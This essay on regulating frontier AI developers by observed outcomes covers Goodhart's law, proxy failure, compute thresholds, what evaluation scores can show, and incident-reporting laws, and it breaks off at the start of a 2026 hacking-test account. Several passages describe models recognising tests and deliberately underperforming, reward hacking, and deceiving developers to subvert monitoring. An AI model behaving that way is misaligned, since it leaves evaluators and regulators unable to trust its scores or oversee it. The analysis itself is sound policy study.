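# Regulating frontier AI developers by observed outcomes, and the gaming of the indicators

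## How regulation by observed outcomes works, and why indicators fail under pressure

In outcome-feedback regulation, the regulator revises the rules based on observed results and compliance data. Versions of it exist for food, chemicals and pollution. Since 2025, some American states have begun to apply the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law defines them differently). The method depends on indicators, which are quantities a regulator uses to judge safety or compliance, such as the number of incidents, a test score, or the amount of computing power used to train a model. Most indicators are proxies for something the regulator cares about but cannot observe directly. A proxy that worked well when nobody had a stake in it can stop working once licences, fines or reputations depend on it.

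### The evidence dilemma

The reason to try regulating AI by observed outcomes is that the technology changes quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature that acts early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The report presents California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, as a partial way out. Under that law, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, including certain incidents, and government bodies gain powers to check the claims. Lawmakers can then draw on the disclosures when writing later rules. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

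SB 53 draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which the state's governor had requested. They recommended "evidence-generating policy" because they judged that a rigorous science of AI evaluation did not yet exist. They thought governments could act before harm occurred, since modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries also count as evidence. They wanted any legal threshold to include a way to change it, or even to replace the metric altogether.

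*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of rule-making. A specific rule, such as a fixed test protocol, gives firms certainty and is easy to enforce, but it goes out of date quickly and encourages box-ticking. A principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" adapts better but is harder to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. An important assumption it lists is that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate, even though they are badly placed to write detailed rules. A regulator that cannot judge this will learn little from observing companies and will probably rely on whatever indicator is available.

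### The feedback loop

American meat inspection, one of the cases in Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), went through all five steps of the loop.

1. Goal. The regulator settles what it wants. For the U.S. Department of Agriculture this was meat that does not make people ill.
2. Indicator. The regulator picks something observable to stand for the goal. Illness appears later and is hard to trace to one plant, so inspectors judged carcasses by look and smell, a procedure that came to be called "poke and sniff".
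3. Data. The regulator arranges for observations. Congress had required continuous inspection of meat plants since the early twentieth century.
4. Inference. The regulator decides what the observations mean. Inspectors took a carcass that looked and smelled sound for a safe one. As processing grew faster and concern about microbes mounted, that inference weakened, because microbial contamination is hard to see or smell.
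5. Revision. The regulator changes the rules. In 1996 the department added a new duty for meat and poultry processors. Each had to analyse the hazards at every stage of production, set limits at the "critical control points" where it could contain them, monitor those limits and keep records open to government inspectors.

After the revision, the loop starts again with new indicators, here the readings at each control point. The old indicator's failure matters for AI because it did not require cheating and could not be detected from inspection reports alone. Inspectors could record every result faithfully while the results became less and less informative about safety, and a contaminated carcass produced the same entry as a clean one. The correction had to come from knowledge gained outside the inspection system, and it took most of a century, which is longer than a regulator of frontier AI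 has.

### Three kinds of rule, and what a regulator learns from each

The 1996 rule differed in kind from the regulation it supplemented. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. Prescriptive regulation, which they call technology-based, specifies the equipment or steps firms must use. Performance-based regulation sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires a firm to write its own plan for managing risk and, in most versions, to follow it.

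A prescriptive rule gives the regulator records of compliance. These show whether firms followed the rule but very little about whether it did any good, and where every firm does the same thing there is nothing to compare. A performance standard gives the regulator measurements of the result itself, which are the most useful feedback it can have, provided it has the resources to take them. A management-based rule gives the regulator plans, hazard analyses and logs, which may reveal risks it would never have thought to ask about, but a good plan is only indirect evidence of a safe product.

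Prescriptive rules suit an industry whose firms are similar and whose technology changes little, while performance standards suit one whose outputs the government can measure cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules where neither condition holds, which seems true of frontier AI. The technology changes within months, and the outcome that worries legislators most is a catastrophe that has not happened, so it can't be measured. SB 53 is mainly a management-based law because developers design their own safety practices under it.

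In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm deciding whether to study its risks compares the cost of planning, *C*, with *E(M)*, the net payoff it expects from acting on what it finds. Left to itself, it will plan only if *E(M) − C* > 0, and it will carry out the plan only if the actual payoff, *M*, is positive. Coglianese and Lazer think both quantities are probably negative in the most common situation, so the state has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through. Enforcing only the follow-through can backfire, because a firm that expects the state to make it act on expensive findings has a reason not to look for them, or to hide them once found. An AI developer's internal tests for dangerous abilities can produce findings that are expensive to act on.

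The record of management-based rules is mixed. Massachusetts required firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan reductions, but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the planned projects. This is encouraging, but the figure is self-reported and could include facilities that carried out only a few projects. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought the approach deserved more attention but doubted that its results would be significant or reliable enough for it to be the main form of environmental protection.

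### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Money can be measured in several ways, and each bank chose the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and a property boom and bust. But the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

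Goodhart's original is milder than the better-known version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart claimed only a tendency in statistical relationships. He connects it with the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that changing the means of control changes the behaviour of the people under control, since they now have a reason to meet the target. He adds that authorities like to show that they have met the targets they set, and may hold back from acting on manipulation they notice so that they can claim success. Similarly, the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) observed in *Reforms as experiments* that ambiguous evidence gives public administrators more control over what gets said about their programmes. A regulator that revises its own rules from its own data is open to the same temptation.

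*Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979) set out what is now called Campbell's law. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". American police work illustrated both effects. Where superiors judged departments by clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, some officers delayed recording complaints until they had solved them, which inflated the rate. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed, so the indicator distorted criminal justice as well.

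Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, but one of his cases is clear. In Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children for fees that depended on the pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and an outside evaluator discovered this. Campbell still thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value once the scores become the goal of the teaching.

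### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Both laws describe a result but do not explain the mechanism behind it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator that cannot observe its true goal, *G*, and so acts on a proxy, *M*, for instance by permitting only cases in which *M* reaches a threshold. The table gives their four variants, with invented examples from meat inspection.

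| Variant | How the proxy and the goal come apart | Regulatory example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score | An agency rewards the plants with the fewest contaminated samples, some of which were merely lucky in their samples |
| Extremal | Extreme scores lie outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship | An agency admits only plants with almost no bacteria, and ends up with plants that use chemical washes at doses nobody has studied |
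| Causal | The regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal | Well-run plants keep thorough records, so an agency orders every plant to keep them, and paperwork improves while hygiene does not |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the proxy | A plant learns when inspectors take samples and cleans just beforehand |

The regressional variant can occur without bad faith or mistakes. If *M* equals *G* plus random error, a very high *M* probably reflects both a high *G* and a favourable error, so *G* will on average be lower than *M*. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental effect and say it affects every inexact measure. It may also have affected central banks in the 1970s, since the measure of money that best fitted past data probably did so partly by luck. Causal failure can occur even when a regulator understands the relationships correctly,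 because the regulator's own action changes them.

Adversarial failure can work through any of the other three. Sometimes a firm exploits an existing indicator for its own purposes. In other cases the regulator's incentive creates the problem, as in the possibly apocryphal story of the British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for this second case, the incentive leads the firm to pursue the sum of its original goal and the regulator's metric, *M*. The sum leaves out the regulator's true goal, *G*, so the firm has an incentive to raise *M* in the cheapest way.

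The differences matter because the remedies differ. Taking more samples reduces the effect of luck on a plant's score, but it doesn't help if the plant knows when the samples will be taken. All these cases count as gaming in the broad sense, which is any improvement in the indicator without an improvement in what it stands for, whether or not anyone intends it.

### The developer, the auditor and the model

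Manheim and Garrabrant note that the damage these effects do depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and making an AI model consists largely of optimisation. A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In the first phase, pretraining, an algorithm runs enormous quantities of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure (people's ratings, another model's judgement, or an automatic check of whether a program runs) assigns a reward, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards behaviour that earned more reward. Throughout the process, the developer runs evaluations,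 which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. It tests intermediate versions, chooses among them, and examines the release candidate for dangerous abilities, sometimes with outside testers. It then deploys the model, often to its own staff first and then to customers, with filters and monitoring around it, and usually keeps updating it.

A test score can therefore measure a finished product and also guide the developer in making it. Meat inspectors had to deal only with measurements of finished products.

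The developer is the most familiar source of distorted indicators. It has commercial reasons to want a good result, and it decides which tests to run, which version to test, how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability, and how much to publish. It can also distort an indicator without meaning to. If a company tries many versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score, it has selected partly for measurement error that raised the score.

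An auditor, the outside body that checks the developer's claims, can corrupt an indicator by passing what it should have failed. It sees only what the developer or the law allows, and if the developer chooses and pays it, it may lose business by being strict. Expertise is also scarce. Three people who wrote or advised on Singer, Bateman and colleagues' report have since moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. These moves don't prove that anyone is biased, but regulators, critics and developers evidently recruit from the same small pool.

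The model itself has no real counterpart in meat inspection. A carcass smells the same whether or not an inspector is present, but a model's behaviour depends on its input, and test inputs may differ recognisably from those in ordinary use. If the model distinguishes the two (evaluation awareness), its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. During training, a model can also earn high scores in ways its designers did not intend (reward hacking), much as the Texarkana pupils' scores could rise without the general learning they were supposed to reflect. Both can happen without the company's staff intending to deceive anyone, and the resulting scores can mislead the developer as easily as the regulator. Fines and lost contracts put pressure on developers and auditors, who have money and reputations to protect, but these penalties can influence the model's behaviour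 only through its developer, and only when the developer can detect that behaviour.

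## Choosing what to measure

Once a regulator has a goal, it has to choose indicators to stand in for it. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese groups the possible indicators into inputs, behaviour and outcomes. Inputs include the rules an agency adopts and the resources it deploys. Behaviour is how firms respond, chiefly whether they comply. Outcomes are changes in the problem that prompted the regulation, such as a fall in the number of people who get ill. Each group is closer to the goal than the one before, and an essay in The Regulatory Review advises officials to measure the ultimate problem whenever they can.

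Measuring outcomes rather than behaviour has drawbacks. An outcome usually appears later than the behaviour behind it, and it has more causes. In his contribution to an OECD project on how governments make regulations, Coglianese stressed that pinpointing the effects of any one procedure takes careful research, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014).

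### Six candidates for frontier AI

Coglianese's groups are meant for judging regulations, but a regulator can also use them to sort what it might measure at an AI company. Inputs are what the developer puts into a model, including training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and money, for which revenue is a convenient measure. Published safety plans describe how the company intends to behave. Evaluation scores fall between behaviour and outcomes, because they record what a model does, but only in a test. Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and realised harm is the outcome itself. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

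| Indicator | Place on the ladder | Closeness to the goal | Speed | Verifiability | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Input | Low; a rough guide to ability | Known before release | High; large training runs need scarce chips | Moderate; other methods can replace training compute |
| Revenue | Input | Very low; shows a company's size | Yearly | High; accountants already audit it | Low, if affiliates count |
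| Published safety plans | Behaviour | Indirect | Before release | Easy to read, hard to check against practice | High; vague promises are easy to keep |
| Evaluation scores | Between behaviour and outcome | Moderate | Before release | Good only if outsiders can repeat the test | High; a developer can train or select for the score |
| Near misses | Early outcome | High, if they share causes with disasters | Days to months after the event | Low; the developer is often the only witness | High; a company can look less or report less |
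| Realised harm | Outcome | The goal itself | Too late for a catastrophe | High for large harms, though the cause may be unclear | Low for large harms |

Compute and revenue are the easiest indicators to verify, but they are also the least direct measures of safety. They can still help decide which companies the rules cover, which is easier than judging whether a company is safe. SB 53, for example, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Covering a harmless company by mistake creates some paperwork, but leaving out a dangerous one is worse because the regulator then learns nothing about it.

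### The case for measuring the outcome itself

The writer Dan Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that people misuse Goodhart's law when they cite it against targets in general. The central banks Goodhart described were targeting the money supply as a stand-in for prices and economic activity. If a bank targets inflation directly, as many now do, it doesn't rely on a statistical relationship that could break. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections was also a very good measure of progress towards eliminating smallpox. Davies concludes that targets "ought to target the thing that you care about", even if something related is much easier to measure. He thinks the real mistake in schools is using a test that doesn't measure the outcome people want, so "teaching to the test" is the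 wrong name for it.

Davies admits that a direct target does not guarantee success, since people can game a system in many other ways. His advice seems right for AI harms that are frequent and limited in each case, such as fraud committed with the help of a chatbot. A regulator could count these cases over time and tighten the rules if the number rose.

Regulating by observed outcomes does not work for catastrophes. A thermostat can correct a cold room because it measures the temperature constantly and an hour of cold does no lasting damage. A regulator that waited for a mass-casualty event would get its first useful measurement after the damage it was supposed to prevent. Until then, the count would be zero whether developers were careful or lucky. Years without a catastrophe from weaker models also provide little evidence about the safety of the stronger ones that replace them.

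Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty, because reactor disasters are very rare. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes how the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by tracking less serious events, such as unplanned emergency shutdowns, out-of-service safety systems and radioactive releases. Inspectors still spent about 5,000 hours a year on baseline inspections at a typical plant with two reactors. The commission's chair thought that a poor safety culture would eventually show up in either the indicators or the inspections. Many of his staff were less confident, and 60% of those who answered questions from congressional auditors expected the new approach to reduce margins of safety. Security and emergency planning remained extremely hard to gauge.

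Engineers know a good deal about how a failed pump can lead to a reactor meltdown, so they have reason to think that certain minor failures come before major ones. Nobody has a comparable account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Near misses are probably still the best substitute for measuring catastrophes themselves, but the regulator has to argue each time that the near miss is connected to a catastrophe.

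### When the outcome arrives late

Performance standards put Davies's advice into law. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) found that enthusiasm for them rested mostly on theory, with little empirical research to support it. He warned that they can work badly when a regulator cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), a summary of the article in The Regulatory Review, he describes cases in which firms met the standard and people still got hurt.

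A standard that measures only one outcome can lead companies to cause harms it doesn't measure, a problem Coglianese calls tunnel vision. American regulators required containers for medicines and household chemicals that children could not open. Adults had trouble opening them too, and many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a test of whether adults could open the containers. Similarly, the first air-bag standard used crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. An AI developer judged only on how often its model refuses dangerous requests could likewise make a model that also refuses many harmless ones.

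New Zealand's leaky buildings are a larger example. Before 1991 the country had a prescriptive building code, which a 1986 review criticised as inefficient and costly. The Building Act 1991 replaced it with broad objectives, such as protecting health and safety, and let builders choose how to meet them. According to May, the Act did not require inspections during construction. Owners could have a building certified by the local authority or by a private certifier, whose certificate the authority had to accept.

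Builders used their new freedom to put up Mediterranean-style houses with a continuous outer skin, untreated timber frames and no drainage gap behind the cladding. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) explains that the industry adopted these features at different times and for different reasons. Each removed one of a conventional house's defences against damp. Water that got in stayed there and rotted the frames. Even the people who had warned about particular changes did not foresee how the combination would fail.

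An official investigation, the Hunn Report, found that the new rules had no performance objective for providing shelter and little detail about keeping out moisture. There was also no approved method for showing that a building was weathertight. Even a better objective would have been hard to check, because the rot developed behind the walls over years. A builder who found a leak would probably have replaced the faulty part without suspecting the design. Local authorities and private certifiers could not judge the new cladding systems, and developers could choose the more lenient of the two. May calls the result a race to the bottom in approvals.

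Symptoms of New Zealand's leaky homes problem appeared in the mid-1990s, but it became a national crisis only in 2002 and 2003. Early reports suggested that it affected up to 18,000 homes. By 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers put the number between 22,000 and 89,000 and the liability at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars. Easton (2010), in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, noted that this liability estimate was the lowest then available and equal to about 6% of annual GDP. Many of the builders had traded through limited companies that no longer existed, so local authorities first bore most of the bill, and central government then took over part of it.

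Economists disagree about whether the reform was a mistake overall. Zuccollo and Hensen cite a rough calculation by their colleague Brent Layton, who put the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values. A productivity gain of 1.8% a year from the freer rules would have been enough to offset it. Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, says the regime demonstrably failed. Its replacement in 2004 was more conservative but still performance-based.

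May does not blame performance standards as such. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble with cladding under more prescriptive codes. But Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until the code had caught up, while in New Zealand the problem was left to get worse. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the rules. The outcome could in principle have been measured, but nobody was measuring it, so builders repeated the fault for years. Layton's calculation is some comfort when the damage is to houses, which people can repair, but not when the harm is irreversible.

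### Governance misspecification

If outcomes come too late, a regulator has to write its rules around proxies. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, describes governance misspecification, which occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy term or metric, so that the rule as people interpret and enforce it no longer serves its purpose. The term comes from AI research, where "misspecification" means that a system doesn't behave as its designer wanted.

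The standard example of a mismatch between a rule and its purpose is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule against vehicles in a park. If the rule is meant to keep diesel fumes away from visitors, it is overinclusive, because it also bans electric cars. If it is meant to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because most loudspeakers are not attached to a vehicle. Some mismatch is acceptable. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

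New technology makes the mismatch worse, and rivals may exploit it. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a system that put missiles on an orbital path but brought them down before they completed a full circle, so they were technically never in orbit. An American law of 1992 required royalties on digital recording equipment, which Congress expected to mean digital tape recorders. Its definition of a digital recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A federal court therefore held that the law did not apply to an early MP3 player that copied its music from computers, although the court recognised that the decision would leave the statute with little effect. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when it defined a self-driving car so broadly that the term technically included ordinary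 new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to replace the law.

One remedy in the article is to state the rule's purpose in its text, so that courts and officials do not treat the proxy as an end in itself. This is easy to do, but there is little empirical evidence that it works.

### Compute thresholds

The main proxy in AI law is training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so the drafters did not think that compute alone determined danger. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but SB 53 uses the same figure of 10^26. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must also assess and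 reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

A common rule of thumb shows how large these numbers are. For a model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, training compute is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of words) in the training data. Leading models in early 2025 used around 15 trillion tokens, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. With that much text, a model with a trillion weights takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. This is just under the Californian line and nine times the European one, which a model with about 110 billion weights would already reach.

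Caputo explains why legislators liked this proxy. When developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, compute and data roughly predicted a model's performance. Large training runs also needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments could track. The threshold therefore kept the burden on a few rich companies, and a regulator could apply it before a model had harmed anyone.

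Training compute becomes a weaker proxy for ability when developers improve their models in other ways. "Reasoning" models perform better partly because they do more computation while answering a question, which is not part of training. Caputo wrote when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs, though he noted that experts disagreed about what this meant. His argument holds even if pretraining still works, as long as other methods add a lot of ability for little training compute. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which closes part of the gap. The EU counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and Caputo thought that this phrase would have to be read quite broadly to cover the new sources of ability.

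A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. *The governance misspecification problem* gives the example of a simple image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As training gets cheaper, the threshold becomes too broad, because more companies cross it with models that are no longer exceptional. It also becomes too narrow, because better methods give models below it capabilities that used to require a much larger training run.

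In 1991 the American government defined a supercomputer, for the purpose of export controls, as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994 and, after several further increases, to 85,000 million in 2000, more than 400 times the original. By then anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept the metric until 2006. Raising the threshold faster would not have helped, because the metric no longer measured what the government wanted to control.

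A developer that wanted to stay below 10^26 could stop a training run at 9 × 10^25 and spend the savings on better data or on longer reasoning when the model is used. It could also build an agent out of several smaller models, each below the line, much as buyers of ordinary computers built clusters. Caputo points out that the EU's duties apply to "models", although systems and agents may be replacing them as the main source of risk. A company might also do these things in good faith, to save money, and the regulator probably couldn't tell the difference.

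Chip makers have already designed products to stay within a legal limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold them there as the A800 and H800. About a year later, in October 2023, the Commerce Department banned those too, and the Commerce Secretary said that she would control any further redesign "the very next day".

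Some dangerous models fall well outside a rule's scope. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "regulatory mismatch" for rules whose object differs from the source of the harm. For example, a rule about large language models would not have covered the small specialised model in an experiment the paper cites. Running on a company's own server, that model took less than six hours to generate 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold for toxicity.

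Even so, *The governance misspecification problem* concludes that a compute threshold was almost certainly necessary for a scheme like Biden's. The alternatives are slower or harder to verify, and a threshold that only decides who must report can be fairly crude. It also helps to have a second way to cover a model. The European Commission can designate a model because of its capabilities, whatever its compute, and must keep the criteria up to date. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions. But Caputo expects the European compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs some way of deciding which models to look at.

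### What has to be true before a test score can stand for safety

Evaluation scores are closer to the goal than compute is, and they arrive before release, so they are the obvious way to judge the models that a threshold picks out. Whether a regulator can enforce a limit on a score depends on how well the score predicts harm. May reports that American meat regulators, who faced this question after 1996, could set enforceable limits for *Salmonella* because they had rigorous studies of the pathogen. They had no comparable data for *E. coli*, so plants ran their own tests and inspectors mainly checked that the tests were done. The science behind AI evaluations seems closer to the *E. coli* case.

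*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three assumptions a developer must make to treat a low score on a test of dangerous abilities as evidence of safety. Evaluators usually list the ways a model could cause harm, design a proxy task for each, and try to get the model to complete it. If the model fails, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability.

- **The list of threats is complete.** Evaluators must have thought of every route to harm that an attacker, or the model itself, could find.
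- **The proxy tasks are valid.** If *D* means that the model can do the dangerous task and *P* means that it can do the proxy task, then "not *P*, therefore not *D*" holds only if *D* implies *P*. Suppose the proxy task is to write code that exploits a software flaw. A model that fails may still get into a company's network by tricking an employee into revealing a password.
- **The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.** A model may fail because they prompted it badly or did not give it the right tools.

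Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify all three for misuse by people. Experts can study what attackers know, and evaluators can have better access than attackers do. For example, a developer can let its testers retrain the model or use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If the testers fail even then, an outsider would probably fail too. This reasoning does not apply if the developer publishes the model's weights, since anyone can then retrain it.

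Barnett and Thiergart are much more doubtful about harm that a model causes by acting on its own. The model might find routes to harm that no human has considered, or reach a goal by a non-human method that does not involve the proxy task. Evaluators would also have to find the true limit of its abilities, but a model that recognises the test may deliberately do badly. They do not see how anyone could currently justify the assumptions in this case.

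Developers also use tests to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add precautions when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this. Three are the assumptions above, applied to future threats and to precursor abilities. The other four concern the forecast:

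- The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursor.
- There is a large enough gap in compute between the two for regular testing to catch the precursor in time.
- Evaluators are tracking everything that increases ability, including data, model design and training methods as well as compute.
- Their forecasts are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart consider the tracking feasible if developers have to report their inputs honestly. They found no rigorous justification for the claims about precursors and the gap, because researchers do not understand well enough how abilities arise in a model, and two abilities may appear together. Forecasters could earn trust through a good track record, but they had none in 2024, and there may not be many generations of models left to build one on before models become dangerous.

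They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications, and that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. They believe nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions, so applying this rule strictly would halt much frontier development. A regulator could require disclosure and justification without the automatic halt. It would then at least know what a given score supports. For example, a score might support a claim about misuse through a monitored service but not about what the model could do by itself.

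## Collecting incident reports and compliance data

Regulators depend mostly on developers' reports to learn how models behave outside tests, and until recently few developers had to report anything. By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

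These laws give regulators two kinds of data. Developers submit compliance data, such as safety plans and risk assessments, on a schedule or with each new model. They report an incident only when they decide that it meets the legal definition, so the wording of that definition largely determines which incidents the regulator learns about.

### What each law requires

The European Union appears twice in the table because its AI Act sets the duty and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details for companies that sign it.

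| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | A yearly anonymised summary, from January 2027 |
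| EU, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Act does not require publication |
| EU, Code of Practice | Companies that have signed its safety chapter | A "serious incident" | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As in the Act | As in the Act |
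| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A safety incident, in terms close to California's | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by that office |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, they are:

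- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception does not count.

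The law also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The model must be likely to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Three of the four reportable events therefore involve actual injury or a catastrophe that has already begun, and only the fourth, deception of the developer, can be reportable before anyone is harmed.

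The state's incident report form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Office of Emergency Services could ask for more, but the law doesn't mention causes, logs or remedies, which a regulator would need to improve its rules.

California's compliance data are more regular. Large developers publish a safety framework, review it every year and issue a transparency report with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, they also send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports, which members of the public can also submit. The Office must review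 what developers send but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

Outsiders will see little of this material. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Very few companies train models above the threshold, so even an anonymised account could identify the company. The Office may have to choose between publishing only a count and publishing a description that reveals which company is involved.

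In Europe, the trigger is wider in some respects and vaguer in most. Providers must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's failure leads "directly or indirectly" to any of the following:

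- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that companies have complained about this. Europe sets no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but a company has to decide what makes harm to property "serious".

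The compliance trainer Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code mentions near misses three times, while the Act does not mention them. A signatory must draw on near misses when it looks for new risks, and must reassess its safety framework if they suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Near misses can also be grounds for updating its report on a model. But a signatory only has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so the regulator may never hear about a near miss that the company learns from.

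The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's SB 53 by also covering potential harm, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53. The main remaining difference for incident reporting is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

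### The Hugging Face incident

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They worked as agents, meaning they could take long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one.

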